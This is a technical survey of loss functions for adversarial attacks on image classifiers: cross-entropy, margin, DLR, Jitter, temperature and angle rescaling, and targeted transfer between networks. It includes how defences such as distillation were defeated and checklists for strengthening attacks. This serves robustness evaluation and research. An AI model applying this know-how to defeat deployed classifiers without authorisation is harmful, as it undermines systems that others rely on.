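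The margin losses also differ, because f6 always weights the target and its rival equally, while Ozbulak and colleagues adjusted the two weights separately.

The studies agree on confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues found that cross-entropy could not raise the target's logit beyond a certain level, even when they rescaled each step, while the logit and margin losses could. They attribute this to the vanishing gradient. The limit matters when an attacker wants the target's logit to lead by a large margin, which is the purpose of κ. It does not affect an attacker who wants the smallest perturbation, because that attack stops long before reaching the limit.

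Ozbulak and colleagues also tested whether other networks could tell the attacked images from genuine ones, though this does not measure what people notice. They generated 50,000 adversarial images with each loss and trained several networks on all four kinds together with genuine images. AlexNet, the weakest of these networks, recognised 53% of the cross-entropy images and 52% of the margin images, but 71% of the logit-loss images and 76% of the signed cross-entropy images. Images from the two losses that produced less distortion were therefore harder for AlexNet to detect. The gap nearly closed with ResNet-152, a much deeper network, which detected between 93% and 99% of each kind.

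### What changes when the attack is tuned

Both of these studies gave every loss the same optimiser settings, which may suit one loss better than another. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) tuned the settings for each loss separately in *HO-FMN*. They started from the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which does not use c. It keeps a distance limit for each image, tightening it while the image fools the classifier and loosening it when the image does not. Between these adjustments, it takes ordinary gradient steps on the loss. The attack uses the loss only for the direction of each step, so the loss's size relative to a distance term no longer matters.

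They combined three losses with several optimisers and step-size schedules into twelve configurations, and gave each one 32 tuning trials on each classifier. The losses were cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR, which divides the margin by a gap between logits so that it does not depend on their scale. They tested twelve classifiers trained to resist attacks, nine on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The attacks were untargeted and used the L-infinity norm.

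Mura and colleagues report that DLR consistently gave smaller perturbations than the other two losses. Plain gradient descent with DLR and a smoothly decreasing step size was the best configuration on six of the nine CIFAR-10 classifiers. However, the leading configurations differ only slightly. On one classifier, the best configuration used DLR and had a median perturbation of 0.051502, while the runner-up used the plain logit margin and had a median of 0.051720. The gap is about a twentieth of one colour step on the 0 to 255 scale. With the same optimiser and schedule as the runner-up, DLR gave 0.051725 and came third.

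They attribute DLR's advantage to its being scale-free, which they say makes the step size easier to tune. But this attack takes the sign of the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, so multiplying the loss by a constant would not change the step. The explanation would make more sense for attacks whose steps depend on the size of the gradient. Scale could still matter in one of the schedules, which uses the value of the loss to decide when to shrink the step. DLR's denominator also changes as the image changes, which can alter the direction of the gradient. Either effect could produce a small advantage, and the experiment does not separate them.

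More recent work suggests that looking for a single best loss may be the wrong approach. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined minimum-norm attacks into sets, ran every attack in a set on each image, and kept the smallest perturbation found. An algorithm chose the attacks using 17 attack-resistant classifiers. At each stage, it added or extended whichever attack most improved the overall result per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the classifier.

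The pool included the same projected-gradient attack with two different losses, cross-entropy and DLR. The algorithm chose both versions for each of the three norms on which they were available, even with the smallest budget of 4,000 queries per image. With 12,000 queries it divided them as follows, counting restarts and targeted runs:

| Norm | Queries for cross-entropy | Queries for DLR |
|---|---|---|
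| L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| L2 | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| L-infinity | 3,200 | 4,300 |

Neither loss can always have found the smaller perturbation, because the algorithm would then have gained nothing by using queries on the other. Each version must have found smaller perturbations than the rest of the team on at least some images when the algorithm added it. The teams also did about as well on 13 classifiers not used in the selection. Their average score there, which measures how close they came to the best result of the whole pool, was within 0.4 percentage points of their score on the original 17.

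These newer results measure untargeted success. Even in the "targeted" runs that Scionis and colleagues included, the chosen class only guides the search, and any misclassification counts as a success. The classifiers were also all trained to resist attacks. Differences between losses could be larger for an attacker who needs one particular class, because the rival classes whose probabilities cross-entropy lowers are then obstacles rather than other ways to succeed. For that attacker, the MNIST experiment remains the most direct comparison of minimum distances here. Its clearest lesson is to avoid losses built on raw probabilities when the attack minimises a weighted sum. The choice between cross-entropy and a logit margin seems to matter much less, provided the attacker searches carefully for c.

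## When the loss gives a misleading or useless gradient

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the search missed one. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab et al., 2021) describes a classifier that still labelled 52% of the test images correctly under a cross-entropy attack, but only 1% under a longer attack with a different loss. Both attacks were white-box, so a lack of access to the model does not explain the first attack's failures.

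### Logits too large for the softmax

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the best-known defence to look stronger because searches for adversarial examples failed. The defender trains a network whose softmax first divides the logits by a temperature T, and records its probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when that network goes into use.

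During training, the second network's logits are divided by T, so they must be about T times larger than usual for its predictions to be confident. They stay large when the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The defence cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%.

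Multiplying the logits of the three-class example by 100 gives 800 for the source, 200 for the target and 100 for the third class. The target's probability is then about 10⁻²⁶¹, which 32-bit floating point rounds to zero. A targeted cross-entropy attack can still work if the loss is computed as −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which software can evaluate safely by subtracting the largest logit first. The loss is then 600, and its gradient has full strength for both the source and the target. But code that computes the softmax before taking the logarithm rounds the target's probability to zero and gets no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner report that outputs and gradients on distilled networks did round to zero, so the problem was probably the order of the calculation rather than the loss itself.

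L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, worked again on distilled networks when Carlini and Wagner either divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax or replaced cross-entropy with the logit margin f6. Their own margin-based attacks reached the chosen target on distilled networks every time, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On the digits, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the perturbation needed, whereas the success rate of an older attack had fallen steadily as the temperature rose.

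Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, since a defence that had appeared to stop 99.5% of attacks stopped none of theirs. Their own figures suggest this is slightly too harsh, because distillation increased the mean L2 perturbation for a random target by 25% on the digits and by 82% on CIFAR-10.

An attack that uses logits can still fail because of how it weighs them. JSMA, an older attack, picks pairs of pixels according to how they change the network's outputs. Its softmax version fails on distilled networks because of rounding. Its logit version also fails, because it gives equal weight to changes in every other class's logit. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not change that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. A margin loss avoids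 this by comparing the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes.

### Rounding before the gradient reaches zero

Rounding can also distort a gradient that has not yet vanished. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy raises the target's logit with strength 1 − p_t, which equals the combined strength with which it lowers the rivals' logits. A computer gets 1 − p_t by subtracting two numbers close to one, and just below one the 32-bit format has steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. When the target's logit leads a single rival's by 15, the true difference is 3 × 10⁻⁷, and rounding can shift it by up to a tenth. The format stores the rival's own small probability accurately. A little past a lead of 17, 1 − p_t rounds to zero but the rivals' probabilities do not, so the attack keeps lowering the rivals' logits but stops raising the target's. This changes the gradient's direction as well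 as its size, so it matters even for signed steps.

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is to multiply the logits by a factor c before computing cross-entropy. They compare the largest possible rounding error, which they take as 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, with the size of the gradient term that decides the attack. Once the target leads, the bound on the relative error is

2⁻²³ / | c (1 − p_t) ∇ₓ(z_t − z_r) |

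where r is the highest rival and p_t now comes from the multiplied logits. The gradient of z_t − z_r does not depend on c, so the best c is the one that makes c(1 − p_t) largest. An earlier loss by two of the same researchers, MIFPE, sets c to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, so that the gap always becomes 1. The new version, T-MIFPE, sets c to t\*/Δ and recalculates t\* at every step.

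With two classes, c(1 − p_t) equals t / (1 + exp(t)) divided by Δ. This is largest at t = 1.28, where it is only 3.5% larger than at t = 1, so the older choice was already close to the best, at least in this simple case.

According to the analysis, the logits should be much larger before the target leads, because the term that matters then is c times the difference between the leader's probability and the target's, which grows with c. Yu and colleagues increase c until the target's probability is about to underflow, or be rounded to zero. In 32-bit numbers, this happens when the target trails by about 103. For logits of 8, 2 and 1, c is about 17, and the logits become roughly 138, 34 and 17. Almost all of the downward push then falls on the highest rival, so the loss acts much like a margin loss. However, there is little rounding error to remove at this stage, because the gradient entries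 for the source and the target are close to 1 and −1 even without rescaling. Large logits can also cause the same problem that defeated attacks on distilled networks, so the code must use the safe form of the calculation.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only untargeted attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. On a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 79.1% with cross-entropy and 40.1% with T-MIFPE, but it was also 40.1% with the ordinary margin loss and 40.2% with MIFPE. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers in the main comparison, T-MIFPE beat cross-entropy by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. It stayed within 0.2 points of MIFPE on every dataset, which fits the small gain in the two-class calculation.

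### Losses that do not depend on the scale of the logits

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, but it changes the softmax and therefore the cross-entropy gradient. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows this on a classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, almost every entry of the untargeted cross-entropy gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more successful.

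Very small logits cause a different problem, even when nothing underflows. If the three logits are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 and the second class is the target, the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Targeted cross-entropy then puts 48% of its downward push on the third class, although that class's logit is already below the target's. With logits 100 times larger, the share would be about 0.1%.

Croce and Hein's answer is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR. They write the targeted version as a quantity to maximise. With the sign reversed, so that the attacker minimises it, it is

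L = (z_s − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

Here z_s is the source's logit, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. If there are four classes, with logits of 8 for the source, 2 for the target, and 1 and 0 for the others, the loss is 6 / 7.5 = 0.8. Multiplying every logit by ten gives 60 / 75, which is still 0.8. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the formula uses only differences between logits.

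The loss needs at least four classes because it uses the fourth-highest logit. The untargeted version divides by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ and needs only three. If a targeted attack used that denominator, the loss would equal 1 and have no gradient whenever the source class ranked first and the target third, because the numerator and denominator would be equal.

The numerator compares the target's logit only with the source's, so the loss can be negative, which seems to indicate success, even when the classifier outputs a third class. For example, logits of 2 for the source, 3 for the target, 5 for a third class and 0 for a fourth give a loss of −0.25. This did not matter to Croce and Hein, who ran the targeted loss against nine classes in turn and counted any misclassification as a success. An attacker who needs one particular class could replace the source's logit in the numerator with the highest logit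 among the non-target classes.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted versions of the losses. Across 43 classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks, their strongest search method reduced average robust accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. The margin loss was close to DLR on average, but on individual classifiers it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better. The losses hardly differed under L2 limits.

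Schwinn and colleagues' loss, Jitter, rescales the logits before the softmax. It divides them by their largest absolute value and multiplies by 10. Logits of 800, 200 and 100 become 10, 2.5 and 1.25, and so do logits of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01. Adding the same constant to every logit changes Jitter's rescaled values, but it doesn't change DLR. For example, adding 100 to logits of 8, 2 and 1 leaves the gaps between them the same, but the rescaled values go from 10, 2.5 and 1.25 to 10, 9.44 and 9.35.

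Jitter then adds random noise to the softmax output and maximises its Euclidean distance from the one-hot vector of the true class. Once an image fools the classifier, the attack also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which favours smaller changes. All of the reported results are untargeted. The classifier that fell from 52% to 1%, by Jin and Rinard, shows what each part contributed in a shorter run:

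| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.3% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 18.3% |
| Euclidean distance with rescaled logits | 18.1% |
| The same with noise | 7.5% |

This network has unusually small logits, and rescaling them accounts for most of the improvement. Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the margin loss, whose gradient direction does not depend on the size of the logits, still left 47.8% on the same network.

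Jitter was the most effective of four losses on all 19 classifiers tested, but its lead over the next best was at most 2.3 points on every classifier except this one. Schwinn and colleagues also tuned Jitter's noise level for each classifier, while the other losses had nothing to tune. A targeted attacker can use Jitter's normalisation directly. The case for the noise is weaker, because it was mainly meant to make untargeted attacks try a wider range of wrong classes.

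### A better loss value without success

A gradient can be accurate and still lead to an image that doesn't fool the classifier. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10 with two perturbed versions of the same image. The true class has a probability of 30.3% in the first and 34.7% in the second, and the cross-entropy loss is 1.196 and 1.057 respectively. An untargeted attack tries to raise this loss, so the first image scores better. But the first attack failed because no other class had more than 20.2%, while the second succeeded because one wrong class had 57.5%.

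Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct a more extreme case with K classes and two perturbations. The first gives the true class a probability slightly above 1/K and every other class about 1/K. The second gives the true class slightly under one half and a single wrong class slightly over one half, so only the second fools the classifier. With ten classes, the cross-entropy losses are close to 2.3 and 0.7, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation, which fails. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, also gives a two-dimensional problem in which maximising the margin finds an adversarial example but maximising cross-entropy does not. These constructions prove that the mismatch can happen, but they don't show how often it happens on real networks.

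Both examples are untargeted, but the same thing can go wrong in a targeted attack. Suppose two perturbations within the budget give these probabilities:

| Perturbation | Source | Target | Third class | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.11 | Fails |
| B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.12 | Succeeds |

Perturbation A has the lower cross-entropy because its target probability is higher, but the source class is still more probable than the target. An attack that returned the image with the lowest cross-entropy would discard B, which succeeds, and report a failure. The logit margin cannot rank a failed image above a successful one, because its sign determines whether an image counts as a success.

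The mismatch is less serious for targeted attacks, because a cross-entropy loss below log 2 puts the target's probability above one half, which guarantees success. Robey and colleagues object that an untargeted attacker maximises an upper bound on the classification error, and a high upper bound does not guarantee an error. They accept the same bound for a defender, who minimises it. A targeted attacker is in the defender's position, because cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on failure and the attacker minimises it. The mismatch matters only when the perturbation budget is too small to raise the target's probability above one half.

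Even in an untargeted attack, the number of classes limits how large the loss can be without a misclassification. With K classes, a loss above log K means that the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher one. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so any loss above log 10, or about 2.3, guarantees an error. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without a misclassification, but this requires the number of classes to grow.

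Liu and colleagues respond to the mismatch by changing the loss during the attack. Their method first lowers the true class's probability. Later stages maximise the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true class, divided by a second gap that grows as the attack suppresses the second-ranked class, then the third, and so on. In 1,000-step untargeted attacks on five classifiers trained to resist attacks, it caused an average error rate 1.6 percentage points higher than an automated attack using DLR did, and 2.8 points higher than the same attack using cross-entropy. The first stage would probably stall on a saturated network because it uses the raw probability.

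### When changing the loss is not enough

Losses computed from the logits differ only in how they weight the gradients of those logits. If the gradients are zero or meaningless, choosing a different loss will not help. Suppose a defender adds a first layer that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on any logit, so cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR all have a gradient of zero. Adversarial examples may still exist a few colour steps away. Researchers use the terms gradient masking and obfuscation for defences that make adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but do not remove them.

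Distilled networks may pose a further obstacle. Dividing the logits by T made L-BFGS work on them, but not the one-step fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. This would happen if the gradient were accurate at the original image but changed direction before the perturbation reached its size limit, though they did not test that.

An attack can also stop at a local optimum, an image that no small step improves even though a better one exists within the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues argue that the margin loss and DLR are especially prone to this because they involve raising one class's score and lowering another's at the same time. Their stronger results fit this argument but don't show that this is the cause, since their method also changes several other things.

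For one classifier, Schwinn and colleagues measured the margin along the straight line from each original image to its final perturbed version. When the attack used cross-entropy, the average margin began to improve immediately and crossed into misclassification 42% of the way along. With Jitter, it stayed flat near the original image and crossed at 63%. Some of the directions that eventually worked therefore gave no early improvement, so an attack that always took the steepest step would tend to miss them.

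The search procedure matters here as much as the loss. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running the attack longer helps little. Their Auto-PGD attack starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far. With cross-entropy, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 classifiers. Most of the exceptions were defences that mask gradients, where the largest fixed step worked best. One would expect this if the local gradient is a poor guide and large steps find successful images partly by luck.

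### Checking whether the search failed

Croce and Hein applied a standard set of four attacks, AutoAttack, to more than 50 published classifiers. In all but one case, a slightly more expensive version found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the standard set lowered it by more than 10 points. Their set tests for any misclassification, but a targeted attacker can use the same kinds of check:

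- Inspect the gradient before taking its sign, and count the zeros. If most entries are exactly zero, the attack has no direction to follow.
- Divide all logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack. The predictions stay the same, so if the success rate changes, the loss was at fault.
- Record the predicted class and the logit margin at every step, and keep the image with the highest margin. This catches successes that a lower cross-entropy value would otherwise replace.
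- Try several random starting points and step sizes. Carlini and Wagner sample new starts from a ball around the original image whose radius is the smallest successful perturbation found so far. If extra starts keep raising the success rate, the search has not finished.
- Run an attack that uses no gradients. AutoAttack includes one, Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image. If it succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradient is misleading.
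- Compute high-confidence examples on an undefended network and try them on the defended one. Carlini and Wagner's examples transferred to a distilled network almost every time once the required logit lead, κ, reached 40, compared with about 20 for an ordinary network.
- Remove the limit on the perturbation. Any valid image is then allowed, including a genuine photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target class, so a targeted attack that still fails has a broken search.

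## Target-logit and rescaled losses for attacking unseen models

Success on the surrogate does not reliably predict success on an unseen model. When Zhao and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the logit loss, both attacks worked perfectly on the surrogate, but on an unseen model the logit loss gave the target class a much higher probability and rank than cross-entropy did. Losses designed for transfer therefore tend to keep changing the image long after the surrogate outputs the target class, usually to widen the logit margin.

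### Why a larger margin might carry over

An attack may raise the victim's margin more slowly than the surrogate's. Suppose both networks start with the logits of the three-class example, where the target trails by 6, and each unit of margin gained on the surrogate adds a third of a unit on the victim. When the surrogate's margin reaches 1, the victim's is still −3.7. The victim outputs the target class only once the surrogate's margin passes 12.

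This reasoning assumes that the two networks respond to some of the same changes in the image. If the attack overfits to the surrogate, the surrogate's margin can keep growing while the victim's stays the same.

### The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss

Li and colleagues wanted a gradient that grows as the attack approaches its goal. They measured the distance to the target in a Poincaré ball, a space in which distances increase without limit toward the surface. Dividing the logits by the sum of their absolute values gives a point u in the ball. The target is a point v just below the surface, with 0.9999 in the target's place and 0 everywhere else. The first part of the loss is the distance between them:

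L_Po = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖₂² / ((1 − ‖u‖₂²)(1 − ‖v‖₂²)) )

The second part, a triplet loss, pushes the image away from the source class s as well as toward the target t:

L_Trip = max(0, D_t − D_s + γ), where D_i = 1 − |z_i| / ‖z‖₂

The full loss is L_Po + 0.01 · L_Trip, with γ set to 0.007. After substituting the definition of D, the triplet term is max(0, (|z_s| − |z_t|)/‖z‖₂ + 0.007). This term reaches zero soon after the target's logit exceeds the source's in absolute value.

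Both parts of the loss depend only on the ratios between logits. For example, logits of 2, 12 and 1 give the same loss as logits of 4, 24 and 2, although the margin is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. Minimizing this loss is therefore unlikely to keep increasing the margin.

The point u may also never get close to the surface, where distances grow fastest. If the target's logit is 30 and the other 999 logits have an average absolute value of 1, the target's entry in u is only 0.03. Li and colleagues did find that this loss's gradient grew over 20 iterations while the cross-entropy gradient shrank, but they describe the growth as mild.

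They tested the loss on six ImageNet networks, computing each perturbation on five and trying it on the sixth. With 20 iterations, the loss raised the average targeted transfer rate from 29.1% for cross-entropy to 38.0%. The Poincaré part alone reached 35.9%, which accounts for most of the gain. These attacks used Xie and colleagues' diverse inputs method, which randomly resizes and pads the image before the attack computes each gradient.

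### Why twenty iterations are too few

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same six architectures but let the attacks run for longer. They combined diverse inputs with momentum and a translation-invariant method, which blurs the gradient to approximate an average over slightly shifted copies of the image. The average targeted transfer rates were:

| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
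|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 57.8% | 88.1% |

The Poincaré-plus-triplet loss had gone from outperforming cross-entropy to doing slightly worse. This test was also too easy to reveal differences between the losses, because each victim model closely resembled some of the surrogates.

With a single surrogate, the logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy grows much larger with more iterations. Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tried them on DenseNet-121. The transfer rate was 26.9% for cross-entropy and 29.3% for the logit loss after 20 iterations, 39.4% and 63.3% after 100, and 42.6% and 72.5% after 300. An attack of 100 iterations took about one second per image, so there was little practical reason to stop at 20.

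The extra iterations mostly revise the direction in which each colour value has moved, rather than making the perturbation larger. With a step of 2 and a budget of 16, a value can reach the edge of its allowed range in eight steps. Diverse inputs help because the network receives a different version of the image each time, so the attack has to find changes that work across many versions. Zhao and colleagues found that diverse inputs alone gave substantial targeted transfer, whereas momentum or translation invariance alone made little difference.

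Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss performs worse because its growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. But the gradient's size affects neither signed steps nor the rescaled momentum given in their paper, so the poor result needs another explanation.

### Raising only the target's logit

The logit loss is the simplest of these objectives:

L = −z_t

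The target-logit loss has a gradient of −1 for the target's logit and 0 for every other class's logit, however confident the surrogate becomes. The attack therefore keeps raising the target's logit until it runs out of iterations or can find no change that raises it further.

The target-logit loss doesn't prevent other logits from rising too. If the target's logit goes from 2 to 9 while the source's goes from 8 to 10, the loss improves by 7 but the classifier still outputs the source class. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies this as a cause of poor transfer and proposes a balanced logit loss that also takes the source's logit into account. It reports improvements across most of the attacks tested.

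This proposal seems to conflict with a result from Zhao and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they found that Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which does lower a rival class's logit, performed about 20% worse on average than the logit loss. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the margin loss gives equal weight to lowering the single highest rival and raising the target, and a different balance could work better.

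Zhao and colleagues also ran attacks with no perturbation limit, starting from random noise. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss had a success rate of 88.1%, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss and 69.3% for cross-entropy. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the logit loss did best at 74.2%, compared with 67.8% for Poincaré-plus-triplet and 54.1% for cross-entropy. Removing the limit narrowed the gap between the two newer losses, but cross-entropy still did much worse than both.

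### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Weng and colleagues tracked the margin during attacks on ResNet-50 by plotting the average logits for 50 images at each iteration. With cross-entropy, the logits of the target and its two strongest rivals rose quickly in the first few iterations. The margin then levelled off, and all three logits fell together. The same happened slightly later with the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its margin kept rising, though the rivals' logits also rose considerably.

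Their remedy is to keep cross-entropy but divide every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. This is the same operation that defensive distillation uses in training, applied here by the attacker. The loss and its gradient become

L_T = −log p̂_t, with ∂L_T/∂zᵢ = (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)/T

where p̂ᵢ is the softmax probability computed from the divided logits. At logits of 2 for the source, 12 for the target and 1 for the third class, ordinary cross-entropy gives the target a probability of 0.99994. With T = 5, the probability is only 0.80, and the gradient is about 640 times larger. Weng and colleagues reason that if the margin normally levels off at some value v, it should now level off at about T times v. In their plots for T = 5 and T = 20, the margin kept rising throughout the attack.

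Temperature also changes the direction of the gradient, which matters more for signed steps. The ratio between the weights on two rivals i and j is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T). For the source and the third class in this example, raising T from 1 to 5 reduces this ratio from 2.72 to 1.22, so the attack lowers the two rivals' logits almost equally.

With 1,000 classes the effect is much stronger. Suppose again that the source has a logit of 8 and the other 998 rivals each have a logit of 0. Ordinary cross-entropy puts 75% of the downward push on the source, but with T = 5 only 0.5% goes there. Since T = 5 transfers much better, spreading the push over many rivals cannot be what makes ordinary cross-entropy transfer badly. If anything, spreading it widely seems to help, since the margin loss, which concentrates the push on one rival, does worse than the logit loss.

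At very high temperatures, every class has a probability close to 1/N, where N is the number of classes. The loss is then approximately

L_T ≈ log N − (z_t − z̄)/T

where z̄ is the average of all the logits. Lowering this loss means raising the target's logit relative to the average. Weng and colleagues note that the classifier's last-layer weights sum to nearly zero across classes, so the average logit barely depends on the image. The gradient is then about 1/T times that of the logit loss. A signed attack ignores the factor 1/T, so the two losses change the image in nearly the same way.

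The measured rates agree with this derivation. Weng and colleagues tried a range of temperatures, with 300 iterations each:

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| T = 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| T = 2 | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| T = 10 | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 13.9% |

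When the adversarial examples were made on ResNet-50, a temperature of T = 100 gave a success rate of 72.3%, almost the same as the logit loss. The best temperature for ResNet-50 is an intermediate one, 5 or 10, while VGG-16 needs a higher one.

### Rescaling by the margin or the angle

Because the best temperature differs between surrogates, Weng and colleagues also proposed a version that sets it automatically. Margin rescaling divides each logit by the gap between the two highest:

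z̃ᵢ = zᵢ / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎)

Dividing the logits by the gap between the top two makes those two differ by exactly 1. MIFPE uses this rescaling to limit rounding errors. Once the target leads, its probability can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. For logits of 2, 12 and 1, the gap is 10, so the loss behaves like cross-entropy with temperature T = 10. The attacker presumably has to treat the original gap as a constant when computing the gradient. With only two classes, the rescaled gap never changes, so the gradient would be zero if the attacker differentiated through the division.

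Angle rescaling uses the last-layer features φ and the target's weights W_t:

L = −(W_t · φ) / (‖W_t‖ ‖φ‖)

The angle loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the image's features and the target class's weights. Minimising it turns the features toward those weights. Doubling the length of the features would leave the loss unchanged, even though it would double every logit margin, ignoring the constant added to each logit. The angle loss still transfers well from some surrogate models, which suggests that transfer depends on more than the size of the margin.

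### How much the surrogate matters

The main comparison by Weng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, each with an assigned target class. They limited perturbations to 16/255 and ran every attack for 300 iterations with momentum, diverse inputs and translation invariance. Each rate is the average of five runs.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 |
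|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7% | 18.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Poincaré-plus-triplet | 54.8% | 15.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 43.5% | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| T = 5 | 77.8% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Margin rescaling | 76.5% | 47.2% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Angle | 77.2% | 47.8% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| T = 5 with angle | 82.4% | 61.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, switching from cross-entropy to the combination of T = 5 and angle nearly doubled the transfer rate, but with Inception-v3 no loss got above 3.3%. The choice of surrogate can therefore matter far more than the choice among the better losses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make good surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers. Even between these two, adversarial examples made with the logit loss transfer much better from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121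 than in the other direction.

Angle rescaling was among the best losses on ResNet-50 but failed on VGG-16, where its success rate was 0.5%, compared with 13.9% for the logit loss. Weng and colleagues do not identify the cause. Combining angle rescaling with a higher temperature, T = 20, raised the rate to 13.3%, still no better than the logit loss alone. Margin rescaling was the most reliable across the four surrogates in this test.

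A slightly hardened surrogate can help more than a better loss. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) reports results for surrogates that included an ordinary ResNet-50 and one hardened by training on attacked images with a very small L2 budget of 0.1. With the logit loss and a variant of diverse inputs, the average transfer rate to five transformers, which are built quite differently from ResNet-50, was 5.7% from the ordinary network and 29.1% from the hardened one.

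### Unlikely targets

A randomly assigned target can also make a loss look more dependable than it is. Zhao and colleagues ranked the classes by the probability the classifier gave them on the clean image and chose targets from different places in the ranking. Weng and colleagues repeated the test from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121:

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.4% | 58.6% | 23.7% | 7.0% |
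| Logit | 83.7% | 83.2% | 71.5% | 52.4% |
| T = 5 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| T = 10 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Margin rescaling | 87.4% | 81.7% | 51.6% | 23.0% |
| Angle | 92.4% | 89.1% | 79.2% | 66.3% |

Margin rescaling did better than the logit loss when the target was the second-ranked class but fell to 23.0% when the target was the lowest-ranked class. This may be because the method divides by the gap between the two highest logits, which can be close to zero while both belong to other classes. Dividing by a small gap is like using a very low temperature, which makes attacks transfer badly. An unlikely target would spend longer in that situation because its logit has to rise further.

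The figures for margin rescaling and cross-entropy should be read with some caution. If the dataset's assigned targets are spread across the ranking, the success rate for a middle-ranked target should be close to the rate in the main comparison. The two rates differ by no more than about two percentage points for the logit loss, T = 5, T = 10 and angle. But margin rescaling scored 51.6% for the 500th class and 76.5% in the main comparison, and cross-entropy scored 23.7% and 42.7%.

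Zhao and colleagues also found a much higher success rate for cross-entropy on the lowest-ranked class, 25.1% rather than the other study's 7.0%, but almost the same rate for the logit loss, 52.8%. In their test, cross-entropy was the best of three losses for the second-ranked target, at 89.9% against 83.8% for the logit loss. In both studies, cross-entropy's success rate falls far more than the logit loss's as the target becomes less likely, but exactly how far it falls is uncertain.

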